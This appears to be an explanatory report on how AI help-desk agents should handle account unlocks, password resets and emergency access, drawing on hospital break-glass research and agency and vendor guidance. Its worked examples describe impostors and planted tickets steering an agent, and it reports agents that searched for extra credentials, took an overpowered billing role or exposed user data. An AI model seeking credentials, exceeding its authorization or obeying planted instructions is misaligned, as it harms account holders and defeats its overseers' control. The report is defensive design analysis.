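2. A separate program sends a code to the phone on file. Maria enters it on a page that the agent can't read, and the program issues a token for one unlock of her account within ten minutes.
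3. The agent calls the unlock tool. The enforcement point takes the account from the token, so the agent can't substitute another. It confirms that failed logins caused the lock, that the agent may act on her account, that she has had fewer than two unlocks that day, and that there is no wave of lockouts across the company.
4. The identity system lifts the lock. Maria receives a notice on her phone and at her private email address, and the log records the agent, the token and the time.
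5. If the account locks again within a minute, the enforcement point refuses another unlock and a person takes over.

One code isn't strong proof of identity, but in the earlier example a plain unlock required only modest confidence. The token covers only an unlock, so it won't help Maria if she has forgotten her password. To reset it, she also needs a recovery code saved on paper, and the system sends the reset link only to an address already on file. If the paper is at home, she has to call the help desk.

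Tom, who administers the identity system, makes the same request and enters the right code. The enforcement point looks up his permissions and refuses because he can reset other people's passwords. He explains that he needs to fix an outage, but this makes no difference. The agent can only open a case for two members of the security team, and neither it nor Tom can choose which two. One calls him on a number recorded before the request, the other checks his identity in person, and each approves from their own account. This could easily take an hour, and it fails if the outage has also locked out the two approvers.

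Next, an impostor claims to be Maria. He knows her username, her manager's name and the payroll deadline, and he convinces the agent completely. The agent starts a recovery request, and the code goes to Maria's phone. He says the phone is broken and offers a new number, but none of the agent's tools accepts one. The agent tries the unlock anyway, and the enforcement point refuses because there is no token. If he plants a ticket telling the agent to send reset links to him, they still go to the address on file. After three failed recovery attempts, the agent can no longer act on Maria's account that day. Maria must now call the help desk, but the impostor hasn't gained access.

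An attacker gets further if he has the account holder's password and has moved her phone number to his own SIM card. He receives the code and gets the unlock, and he can log in if her second factor is a text message to the same number, even though every check has worked as designed. The notice to her private email may alert her, and her permissions let him read employees' bank details but not release the monthly payment. The recovery program could check for a recent SIM change before it sends a code, and require the paper code if it finds one.

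## Emergency overrides by people and by agents

At Maria's company, two members of the security team must approve before Tom's administrator account can be unlocked, but the outage he wants to fix may have locked them out too. Organizations prepare for this with emergency access, which overrides the normal access rules in a crisis. An override sets aside a protective block while the reason for the block may still be present. Emergency access is also called break-glass access, a name that *Misuse of ‘Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* traces to breaking the glass to pull a fire alarm.

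Much of the evidence on overrides comes from hospitals, where a mistaken refusal can injure someone. In *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian thesis on access to patient records, Hystad (2014) notes that most safety-critical systems refuse access when in doubt, while health care allows it. Allowing access when in doubt reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

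### How emergency access works

Suppose a doctor in an emergency department is treating an unconscious patient whose records belong to another ward. Her role doesn't let her open them. With the safeguards that Hystad describes as common, emergency access works roughly like this:

1. The record system checks whether her role includes the emergency function.
2. She enters her password again and writes down why she needs the record.
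3. The system opens part of the record. If she needs another part, she has to invoke emergency access again.
4. Her access ends after a set time.
5. The system records what she did in a separate log and may alert someone.
6. A reviewer later compares her reason with the care the patient received.

*Fact sheet 14 Access control*, from Norway's health sector code, requires staff to document the justification for emergency access and the organization to follow up each use as a nonconformity, the term for a departure from normal procedure. If the patient's life or health is at risk, staff may even open information that the patient has asked to keep closed.

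The system grants access without verifying the stated reason. A curious colleague who invents a patient in cardiac arrest gets in as quickly as a doctor with a real emergency. The password shows who opened the record, and the time limit restricts how much that person can read, but only a later review can establish whether the access was justified.

### What US health law requires

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires the organizations it covers, including hospitals, insurers and contractors that handle patient data for them, to have a procedure for emergency access. The current text in eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* marks the "emergency access procedure" as "Required". Automatic logoff is "addressable", which means an organization must assess it and may use another measure if the specification doesn't suit its circumstances. The rule therefore gives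 organizations more discretion over automatic logoff than over emergency access.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* (2009) already required organizations to establish, and use as needed, "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency." The requirement doesn't specify who may use the procedures, how long access may last or who must review it. It doesn't require an override button, since a procedure for reading backup copies during a power failure could also satisfy it. A separate standard in the same section requires organizations to record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data.

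HIPAA's general access standard covers "persons or software programs" to which an organization has granted rights, so a hospital could give an AI agent access to records. However, HIPAA's emergency provision contains no guidance on whether the agent may decide that an emergency exists.

### Emergency accounts for administrators

The usual emergency in an identity system is that no administrator can log in. Microsoft recommends keeping two or more emergency accounts for use only when normal administrator accounts don't work. These accounts exist only in Microsoft's cloud, so they still work if the organization's own servers fail. Each permanently holds the Global Administrator role, which has very broad powers. Tiffiany (2026), in *Don't Get Locked Out*, a post on Microsoft's community site, says the accounts let an organization restore services, manage users and adjust security settings.

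Unlike the doctor's access, these rights have no time limit. Microsoft also advises against assigning the accounts to individuals, because the assigned person may be away or have left when the organization needs the account. But a login to a shared account doesn't show who used it. HIPAA's access standard requires a unique name or number to identify and track each user, so a hospital would need to think carefully before adopting such accounts for systems that hold patient data. Any organization could restore some accountability by keeping a signed record of who took the security key from the safe.

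Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* calls for testing emergency accounts every quarter and replacing their credentials every 90 days, or immediately after a change of personnel. Microsoft warns that without tests, administrators may discover during a crisis that the credentials have expired or that the alerts don't work. The organization should detect, log and investigate every use of these accounts.

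Rule changes can also make an emergency account unusable. NVISO (2024), a security consultancy, warned that from October 15, 2024, Microsoft would require multi-factor authentication for its main administration pages, including for emergency accounts. A password in a sealed envelope would no longer be enough to sign in to those pages.

*Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account (2025)* proposes a software identity as a backup for emergency access accounts. It would have the Global Administrator role, because nobody can predict what will go wrong, and would log in with a key that never leaves a hardware device. Every login would set off alerts through several channels, and a separate system would check that the alerts still worked. A poll of administrators about the idea drew 817 votes and showed no clear consensus.

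This proposal doesn't support giving an AI agent emergency access, because a person still has to fetch the hardware device and decide to use it. An agent that could use the key without a person would hold every power in the identity system and could remove its own limits. It might also be unavailable during the outage if it depends on the identity system it is supposed to repair.

### Allow first, check afterwards

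Emergency access is an exception in a system that normally refuses unauthorized actions. *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) proposed a more general alternative, which Povey called optimistic access control, in which the system allows many unusual actions and an administrator checks them later.

Povey gives the example of an employee who arrives early to print a proposal before a deadline. Someone has changed the printer's configuration, and the administrator can't be found. The employee could fix the configuration file but doesn't have permission to edit it. That restriction is normally sensible, but here it means missing the deadline, and the administrator could hardly have foreseen that the employee would need to edit the file.

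Povey divided actions into three groups. The system always allows "legitimate" actions and always blocks "dangerous" ones. "Questionable" actions go beyond a user's normal rights but may be justified. A conventional system blocks these too. Povey would allow them on the assumption that most are honest, then let the administrator undo any that aren't and discipline the user.

The approach requires that users are generally trustworthy and rarely need to take questionable actions, and that the administrator can repair the damage. Povey turned these conditions into rules for the software. The software must identify the user, and only an administrator may decide who can use which actions. Each permitted action needs a matching action that returns the data to a valid state. The software must also log enough information to reverse the action, and users must be able to add to the log but not alter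 it.

He built a prototype called tudo for Solaris, a Unix operating system. It asks for the user's password, intercepts the program's attempts to open or change files, and saves what it needs to restore them. If the space for logs fills up, tudo stops the session and reverses its changes, so a user can't avoid being logged by filling the disk. An agent's enforcement point could similarly refuse any override it can't log.

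With the prototype, a user could also loosen the permissions on an important file, use the file in an ordinary session that tudo didn't record, and later say the change was an accident. The administrator could restore the old permissions but would never know what the user had done with the file. As one remedy, Povey suggested letting users loosen permissions only during a recorded session. Unless the user reversed the change before the session ended, tudo would undo everything.

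That remedy would suit an agent that needs extra rights for a few minutes to complete a task. It wouldn't help with a request to give a new colleague access to a folder, since that access has to continue after the session ends.

Povey thought optimistic access control might be justified for urgent, collaborative work such as health care, but that the risk of fraud outweighed its benefits in accounting and financial systems. He also suggested requiring several people to request a questionable action together. In *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, Peisert and Bishop (2010) describe too little access as a denial of service for people trying to do their jobs, and argue that break-glass methods still have gaps.

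### Whether an agent meets Povey's conditions

An agent can satisfy the condition about repair only for some actions. As the earlier discussion of reversibility showed, ending an impostor's session doesn't make him forget what he read. The cost comparison from the section on unlocking can include this. Let p be the chance that an override is justified, L the loss if it isn't, and u the share of that loss that nobody can undo. R is the cost of repairing the rest, C is the cost of reviewing each override, and W is the cost of making an honest person wait. Allowing first makes sense if

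(1 − p) × (R + u × L) + C < p × W

The table uses invented values: p = 0.98, L = $20,000, R = $200, C = $5 and W = $100.

| Share of the loss that nobody can undo | Expected cost of allowing first | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9 | $98 | Allow |
| 10% | $49 | $98 | Allow |
| 50% | $209 | $98 | Wait |

With these values, the answer changes when about 22% of the loss is permanent. The permanent share is well below that for a wrongly shared folder of lunch menus, but probably above it for Maria's access to employees' bank details, because nobody can take the details back once an impostor has copied them.

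The accountability condition is harder for an agent to meet. In *Retroactive Security*, Lampson (2013) makes a broad case for dealing with security breaches after they happen. He observes that burglars stay away from his house because they fear jail, and that banks can undo almost any transaction. An employee who misuses an override can lose her job, but an agent doesn't face that penalty, and a warning in its instructions is only more text for the model to process.

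When an agent makes a mistaken change, the consequences fall on the employer, the vendor or the engineer who configured it. They have good reason to prevent errors in general, but none of them decided to make that particular change. A detailed log helps only with finding the mistake. Correcting it may be easier with agents than with people, because an engineer can remove a tool from every copy of the agent at once, while a help desk has to retrain each clerk.

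Responsibility can also rest with the person who made the request, if the system knows who that is. If Maria has logged in and asks an agent for a colleague's folder, her employer can question her the next day. Povey's system also required a password first. If a stranger claims to be Maria and to have lost every credential, the employer has nobody to hold responsible. Granting access first and reviewing it later is therefore much easier to defend for requests from people who have logged in than for account recovery.

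Finally, Povey assumed that questionable actions would be rare. One employee editing a printer file can create only a limited amount of work for a reviewer, but an agent can make hundreds of exceptions in a short time, and all of them may contain the same error.

### When the exception becomes routine

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined one month of access logs from a record system at eight hospitals in central Norway. Staff had an initial set of rights and could extend them by choosing or writing a reason. These overrides weren't rare.

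In that month, staff used this override more than 295,000 times to reach the records of 54% of the 99,352 patients. Of the 12,258 users, 43% used it at least once, and they averaged about 56 uses each. Hystad reports that the override accounted for 17% of all the times staff opened a record.

Rostad and Edsberg concluded that the overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. The log was too large to check for misuse, and many of the recorded reasons came from a fixed list or explained nothing. At two minutes per entry, reviewing one month's log would have taken more than 9,800 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 60 people.

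Staff often have legitimate reasons to open records that their roles don't cover, because patients move between departments and their diagnoses change. The logs are therefore not evidence that most of these users were snooping. Rostad and Edsberg used the useful reasons in the log as a guide to which rights the hospitals should have granted normally. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems (2009)*, a doctoral thesis on the same problem, similarly concludes that access rules should follow the process of care.

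The hospitals also had a stricter function for real emergencies, which staff rarely used. Hystad gives 67 uses in the month, or 0.07%, compared with 54,096 for the ordinary override. Both numbers match shares of the patient total, so they probably count patients rather than uses, but the gap is large either way. The stricter function may have discouraged casual use, or staff may not have needed it because the easier override already opened nearly everything.

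At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, a project found that overrides accounted for about 15% of all opened documents. A third of the most frequent users didn't consciously choose the reason they gave. In interviews, 17 frequent users split about evenly between calling the step irritating and saying people get used to it. Hystad's 2014 study surveyed users and system managers in several rounds and also used reports from a hospital database. It found that staff still relied heavily on overrides and that nobody systematically followed up the logs.

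Nurses show a similar habit with automated medicine cabinets, where an override lets them take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, reports that nurses often used overrides when nothing was urgent, partly because of queues at the cabinet and confusion about the rules. The review suggests tying each override to a medical indication, which would show administrators what the normal process fails to provide.

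Software can narrow down what people have to review. In an Oslo University Hospital pilot that ended in 2012, a program compared about 7.3 million record openings with patterns that might indicate snooping. It gave 150 of them an especially high score, and managers followed up 29. That number is manageable, but these figures don't show how much misuse the program missed.

Review can also deter honest staff from reading information they need. In one survey that Hystad cites, 5.1% of respondents had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the system would record it. In another, 14.7% agreed at least partly that logging had stopped them from reading information they needed. An agent wouldn't feel this pressure, so logging wouldn't deter it from justified or unjustified actions.

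A written reason for an override is particularly weak evidence when an agent supplies it. If a tired nurse types a single letter as the reason, it looks suspicious, but a language model can produce a fluent, specific explanation for every override, including the wrong ones. The enforcement point should therefore require something it can check, such as the number of an open incident that a person declared.

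The employer should also cap an agent's overrides at the number its reviewers can examine. If a single reviewer has an hour a day and needs five minutes per case, the limit is 12 a day. If the agent regularly reaches that limit, the Norwegian experience suggests checking the normal access rules before raising it.

### Systems that disable accounts on their own

Automated defenses also act first and check later, but they take access away. A security program that sees signs of a stolen password disables the account immediately, which can stop a thief within seconds. If the program is wrong, an administrator can turn the account back on, but the user can't recover the hours lost while locked out.

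A program that disables stolen accounts can have high overall accuracy even when most of the accounts it disables are legitimate. Suppose thieves have taken over 10 of a company's 5,000 accounts, and the program catches 90% of them but wrongly disables 1% of the rest. It disables 9 stolen accounts and about 50 legitimate ones. Only 15% of the accounts it disables are stolen, although it classified nearly 99% of all accounts correctly. For 90% of the accounts it disables to be stolen, it could wrongly disable only one of the 4,990 legitimate accounts.

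An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it measures. In the DALock simulations, 0.08% of honest users had an unwanted lockout in 180 days, which would be four people at this company. That figure doesn't show what share of all lockouts hit honest users, because that share also depends on the number of attacks.

Even basic counts can be missing for real incidents, as they were for the Entra and Dashlane lockouts. A buyer should ask a vendor how many accounts its program disabled, how many of those decisions were later reversed as mistakes, and how many thefts it missed. The number of reversals alone can mislead, because an administrator may restore a stolen account by mistake, and an honest owner may give up without contacting the administrator.

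Whoever reverses an automatic block needs the evidence behind it, such as a login from a strange device. If a program blocks a thousand accounts at once, the cause may be a fault in the program. The person deciding then needs the authority to stop the program as well as restore the accounts, because otherwise the program may block them again a minute later.

If an automated defense can disable emergency accounts, one faulty alert could shut out every administrator. But exempting them removes a protection from the most powerful accounts in the company. A reasonable compromise is to exempt them and immediately alert several people whenever one is used, since legitimate logins should be rare enough for somebody to check each one.

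### One agent to lock and another to unlock

An employer could divide the work between two agents, one that disables suspicious accounts and one that restores access, so that a single mistake wouldn't affect both decisions. For example, an agent that had mistakenly decided to trust a caller couldn't also turn off the alert about that caller.

Having a separate agent lock accounts adds more protection when the two agents make different mistakes. If an impostor fools the unlocking agent 2% of the time and the locking agent fails to notice him 10% of the time, he gets past both in 0.2% of attempts, provided the errors are independent. But if both agents run on the same model and read the same planted ticket, whatever fools one may fool the other, and he could get past both in close to 2% of attempts.

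Giving the locking and unlocking agents separate evidence matters more than giving them separate names. The locking agent can use login records and device data, while the unlocking agent uses proof of identity that another program has verified. The agents should exchange fixed codes, such as "failed logins" or "reported theft", instead of explanations in ordinary language. An attacker may be able to choose a device name or write part of a ticket, and an explanation that quoted this text could carry an instruction from one agent to the other.

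The two agents also need an order of authority. Without one, the first may lock Maria's account because of an attack, the second may unlock it because she proved her identity, and the first may lock it again. Each agent would have answered its own question correctly, but each round would give the attacker more guesses and Maria another failed login. After the second lock, the account should stay locked until a person has reviewed both sets of evidence.

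An agent should generally have wider authority to lock accounts than to unlock them, because a mistaken lock costs less. One wrong lock costs $100 for a few hours' wait, compared with $20,000 for a theft. But if a faulty agent locked out all 5,000 employees, the waiting would cost $500,000, and criminals could try to trigger such a lockout. With a cap of 50 locks an hour, the agent could lock out only 1% of the staff in an hour unless someone approved more. The cap would also slow the response to a real mass theft, so the people who can raise it need to be able to respond at night.

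### Agents that went beyond their authorization

A person who uses a break-glass (emergency) override knows that she is making an exception. In the cases that developers have described, agents exceeded their limits during ordinary work, without anyone declaring an emergency.

The Anthropic agents searched for other credentials and chose too powerful a billing role without any stranger trying to deceive them. Meta's internal agent also exposed user data in March 2026 without an impostor being involved.

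These cases differ in how much a later review could have repaired. If Anthropic's automatic checker hadn't blocked the billing role, an administrator could have removed it later, but its holder might already have passed rights to someone else. Meta could close off the exposed data but couldn't make people forget what they had seen. Povey's scheme would treat a change to who can see user data as dangerous and block it in advance unless someone with authority over the data had approved it.

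Anthropic's main change was to put that checker between its coding agent and risky actions. Anthropic chose the 52 real cases in its test of the checker because they had gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents overstep. An employer estimating that rate for its own agent would need to count ordinary tasks as well as failures.

A blocked agent needs a permitted next step, or it may look for a way around the block. The employer could give it a tool that sends the person on duty an alert with the account name and the reason code for the block, but can't change anything. The agent could then raise the alarm for Tom during an outage, while a person kept the emergency key. Impostors would also try to trigger these alerts, so the tool should combine repeated requests about one account into a single message. Otherwise, the person on duty may start to ignore the alerts.

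## What standards and vendors prescribe for agents

Government agencies, security specialists and software vendors have published advice on what AI agents may do with other people's accounts. The fullest government guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber security, wrote it with CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance doesn't mention account lockouts, so an employer has to infer from its general advice whether an agent may unlock Maria's account. Vendors give more specific advice, but they also have products to sell.

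### Who wrote the guidance and whom it binds

CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on May 1. It consists of recommendations, which no employer has to follow.

NIST has not yet made recommendations. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public what a project on agents' identities should cover. They asked how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, how to tie that action to the person who approved it, and how to keep logs that nobody can tamper with. They also asked how to give an agent least privilege when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. This is hard for a general office assistant but easier for a help desk agent, because the employer can list in advance the few actions it needs.

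NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk scheduled for November 10. The project, still only planned, would produce a practice guide with examples built from commercial products. NIST suggested examples from office work, security and software development, and put off public-facing agents until a possible later round. A tool like Meta's would therefore fall outside the first round, and an employer's help desk agent would fit only loosely.

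NIST is also preparing overlays, which adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue of security measures to particular kinds of systems. As of October 20, 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed agents among its "proposed use cases", and the outline it offered for download covered predictive AI. NIST had just renamed the project from COSAiS because an executive order required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Readers may need to search for the finished overlays under both names.

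The third body of guidance comes from OWASP, an open community of security specialists. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025) is a voluntary list of risks and ways to reduce them, released in December 2025 with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies.

Older rules may still bind an employer. The payment card standard, for example, requires an identity check and approval before a credential change, and a company that handles cards must meet this requirement even if an agent does the work.

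### Which privileges an agent may hold

The six agencies advise organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which, read strictly, would rule out password resets. They probably mean that an agent should start with such tasks and get more authority as its operator learns how it behaves. In their conclusion, they tell organizations to begin with low-risk tasks. They also recommend human approval before high-impact actions, which would be pointless if agents did only low-risk work. They recommend widening an agent's access in phases and withdrawing some of it after failures.

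They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. For lockouts, an employer could raise the limit on failed login attempts from three to ten, which would prevent many of the requests an agent would otherwise handle.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. Blocking changes to the agent's own account isn't enough to enforce this, because an agent that gets its rights from a group could add to them by changing the group's permissions. The agencies also say an agent shouldn't pass authority to another agent without approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

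One of the agencies' scenarios resembles a help desk. An organization's agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organization adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing the component's privileges. The software checks permissions only once, when it starts, and reuses the results. An attacker who takes over the component can therefore use sensitive account functions through the agent, then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend that a central service check identity and authorization for every request while the agent runs.

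OWASP covers the same problem in the third entry on its list, "Identity and Privilege Abuse". It says it wrote the entry in response to incidents in which leaked credentials let agents act far beyond their intended scope. Auth0, which Okta owns, says in its post *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* that the entry also covers confused deputies, credentials an agent keeps between sessions, and changes made between a check and the action it was meant to control.

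A user's permissions could easily change while a help desk agent is handling a request. The agent might check that Maria has an ordinary account, then wait while she finds her recovery code. If someone makes her an administrator in the meantime and the agent relies on its earlier check, it resets an administrator's password under the rules for an ordinary account. The enforcement point needs to look up her permissions at the moment of the reset.

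Descope, which sells identity software, quotes OWASP's main remedy as "short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens per task" with a separate identity for each agent. Aikido, another security vendor, adds that a policy should authorize every action.

The longer a stolen credential keeps working, the more accounts a thief can take over. Okta's *AI Identity Security Compliance Checklist* (2026) gives the example of replacing agents' credentials every 90 days. A credential stolen at a random moment in that period would work for another 45 days on average. At 12 resets an hour, the thief could take control of 12,960 accounts in that time. A token that allows one reset of one account within ten minutes would give him one account at most. Okta also recommends using temporary credentials and revoking credentials immediately when someone detects a threat, but revocation helps only after someone discovers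 the theft.

An employer using Entra could limit an agent to Microsoft's Password Administrator role, which would keep it from resetting Tom's password. The agent could still reset any ordinary user's password, so the role needs an enforcement point and a cap in front of it. Microsoft wrote the role for human administrators, so the employer should confirm that Microsoft allows an agent's identity to hold it.

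### Help desk agents in vendors' documents

In the chapter on help desk agents in *AI Agents in the Enterprise*, Okta recommends that a person approve every password reset, every grant of access to an application and every action that modifies permissions in the company's directory. The request should go to the approver by phone notification or email and show what the agent wants to do, for whom and on which systems. If nobody answers in time, the request expires. This prevents someone from approving an old request by mistake days later, but it also leaves a user locked out if the only approver is asleep.

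Okta's own product handles approvals with a standard called CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication). It works roughly like this:

1. The agent asks the identity system for permission to take a specific action.
2. The identity system sends the details to a registered phone through a channel the agent can't influence.
3. The phone's owner approves or refuses.
4. After an approval, the identity system gives the agent a token for the action.

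Okta describes the phone as belonging to "a user", which makes sense when someone confirms a purchase they asked an agent to make. For a password reset, it matters whose phone receives the approval request. If it goes to Maria's phone, her approval is evidence that the person asking is Maria, and no employee has to be involved. But she can't approve if she has lost the phone, and an impostor could keep requesting resets until she approves one by mistake. If the request goes to a supervisor instead, the supervisor can judge whether it looks sensible but may not know who is typing in the chat. Okta's advice for help desks doesn't specify whether the user or the supervisor should approve.

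Okta's checklist also calls for a verified person to sign in at the start of every agent session. A manager who wants access for a colleague can do this, but Okta's model doesn't serve employees who are locked out, who most need a help desk and can't sign in.

The white paper is more helpful on agents that start other agents, where Okta recommends separate authorization at every handoff. A help desk agent might start one agent to query Active Directory, another to check cloud permissions and a third to read recent tickets, and each may inherit all of the help desk agent's rights. The agent that reads tickets should have the fewest rights because it is the most exposed to planted instructions and doesn't need to reset passwords.

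Okta's statistics deserve less trust. It says that 91% of organizations run AI agents and that only 54% can see exactly what their agents are doing. It concludes that the other 46% "are employing rogue actors", but an agent that nobody watches closely may be doing its job well. Okta sells products for all the measures it recommends, and it offers no evidence of how much those measures reduce wrongly granted resets.

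Okta's chapter doesn't cover account unlocks, which Harmony's agent performs without IT staff. Harmony's list of five automatic steps, from receiving the request to notifying the employee, doesn't include an identity check. Harmony mentions the check only in a separate description of what the employee experiences.

Harmony may rely on the employee being signed in to the chat program where she asks for help. That would be reasonable evidence for a plain unlock, but anyone using her open laptop would also pass. A buyer should ask Harmony to demonstrate the check. Harmony also claims that employees no longer have to wait for a technician, but gives no measurements of the time saved.

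### Logs and off switches

The six agencies recommend logging every change to identities and privileges and auditing the logs regularly. Agents shouldn't be able to write to the logs, and deleting records should require a person's prior approval. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs and nothing checks whether the insider is authorized to request that.

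They also advise using independent monitoring to compare agents' reports with system logs. Harmony records unlocks in its own activity history, which may not reveal a fault in Harmony's software. An employer could use a separate program to match every unlock in Okta or Entra to the proof of identity that authorized it, and report any unlock that lacks such proof.

Okta suggests looking for unusual volumes, such as an agent that normally opens 15 customer records a day suddenly opening 500 in ten minutes. This check would catch an attacker who works quickly, but probably not the Instagram attackers, who averaged only 19 accounts an hour. The check can also raise false alarms, since an agent's workload will jump when an attack locks out half the company.

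In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) followed up with advice on monitoring, interrupting and halting agents. Okta offers a "universal logout" that ends all of an agent's sessions and cancels its tokens on every connected system. Halting an agent can leave Maria worse off than before she asked for help if it has removed her old phone but hasn't yet registered the new one. The tool should make both changes together or neither. Staff also need to be ready to take over the queue, and someone has to check the accounts the agent changed before it stopped, since halting it doesn't invalidate a password it gave to an impostor.

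### What the sources say about each action

The table shows what the joint guidance and the two vendors specify for the four actions. An empty cell means the source gives no rule for that action. NIST's draft sets no rules, and the OWASP remedies that Descope and Aikido report apply to all actions alike, so neither has a column.

| Action | Type of account | Joint guidance | Okta's advice for help desks | Harmony's unlock agent |
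|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking | Ordinary | | | Allowed without IT staff after failed logins or an automatic lockout |
| Unlocking | Privileged | | | The same, with no exception stated |
| Resetting a credential | Ordinary | | Approval required for passwords | |
| Resetting a credential | Privileged | | Approval required for passwords | |
| Changing a second factor | Ordinary | | | |
| Changing a second factor | Privileged | | | |
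| Changing permissions | Ordinary | | Approval required | |
| Changing permissions | Privileged | Forbidden for the agent's own privileges | Approval required | |

The joint guidance still applies to the rows where its column is empty. It calls for human approval of any high-impact action, but the employer has to decide which actions are high-impact. The agencies' examples are system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records, so it is unclear whether resetting Maria's password would qualify.

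The two empty rows for second factors are the most worrying. At Clorox, the clerk allegedly reset the caller's second factor right after resetting two passwords. An employer that copied Okta's list word for word would require approval for password resets but might let an agent replace the phone used as a second factor without approval. An attacker who already had a password would then only need to get the agent to replace the phone.

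Okta and Harmony also don't distinguish between ordinary and privileged accounts. Okta's phrase "privileged actions" describes what the agent does, regardless of whose account it is, so a reset for Tom needs the same single approval as one for Maria. Harmony's stated exceptions don't include an administrator's account locked by failed logins.

Okta advises having a person approve resets but doesn't mention unlocks, so Harmony's product doesn't contradict that advice. The two could conflict on Entra, where ending a lockout may involve a password reset. If Harmony's agent resets a password there, it does so without the approval Okta advises.

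### Approval for every privileged action, or only for risky ones

In its help desk advice, Okta bases the need for approval on the type of action. Every password reset needs approval, regardless of who the user is or how strong the proof of identity is. Okta reasons that resets take effect immediately and are hard to undo, and that access granted for one ticket may last long after the ticket is closed. A compromised agent could also use its access to one system to reach others.

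The six agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by risk, based on their potential impact, how likely something is to go wrong, and whether anyone can reverse the result. Several agents would have to agree on a moderate-risk action, and a high-risk action would also need a person's approval. Agreement among agents adds little protection if they share a model and see the same evidence.

In its checklist for AI agents in general, Okta recommends basing approval on risk, with a person approving "sensitive operations" such as deleting a database or spending more than $1,000. Okta wants to prevent agents from taking critical actions on their own without making them wait for a person at every step.

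The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose Maria's manager asks an agent to let her read a shared folder of lunch menus. Under Okta's help desk rule, this needs approval if it changes directory permissions. Under the agencies' approach, the employer could classify it as low-risk and allow it without approval. Suppose instead that an attack locks accounts across the company and the agent is about to unlock hundreds of them. Okta's list doesn't cover unlocks, but under the agencies' approach, the employer could judge this risky enough to require a person to review it first.

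A rule based on the type of action is hard to get wrong because the enforcement point only has to recognize a reset. A risk-based rule requires an estimate of how much damage someone could do with an account, and it may miss an ordinary account that owns a powerful application. Attackers can also stay under a threshold. Two payments of $600 avoid a $1,000 limit, and several small permission changes can together give an account an administrator's rights. A risk-based rule therefore has to assess related requests together.

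The argument for less human review is that people's attention is limited. *The Authority Gap*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals, calls reliance on human review a "dangerous fallacy" for fast-moving agents. ASIS argues that the reviewer becomes a weakness when an agent processes thousands of data points per second. That is plausible for an agent watching network traffic, but a help desk is much slower. Birmingham's 14,675 calls a year come to about 40 a day, which one person could review.

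But reviewers have to check each request carefully. Suppose an agent handles 200 requests a day (150 unlocks, 45 password resets and 5 permission changes), and a proper check with a call-back takes five minutes.

| Rule | Approvals per day | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves everything | 200 | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| A person approves all resets and permission changes | 50 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
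| A person approves all permission changes and the 5 resets with weak proof of identity | 10 | 50 minutes |

These numbers are invented, but five minutes is also about how long the Birmingham desk took to restore access from start to finish. Careful approval can therefore use up most of the time the agent was supposed to save. Approving requests with a quick tap avoids that delay but, judging by Anthropic's test, stops little fraud.

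Okta's rule also requires the same effort whether Maria has entered a saved recovery code and used a working passkey or has lost both. A supervisor adds little in the first case and helps in the second only by calling her back.

The agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. Okta similarly recommends a fixed policy that sorts permissions into those an agent gets automatically, those that need approval and those it can never have. Neither would let the model rate the risk of its own request, which matters at a help desk because the model would base its rating partly on what an impostor told it.
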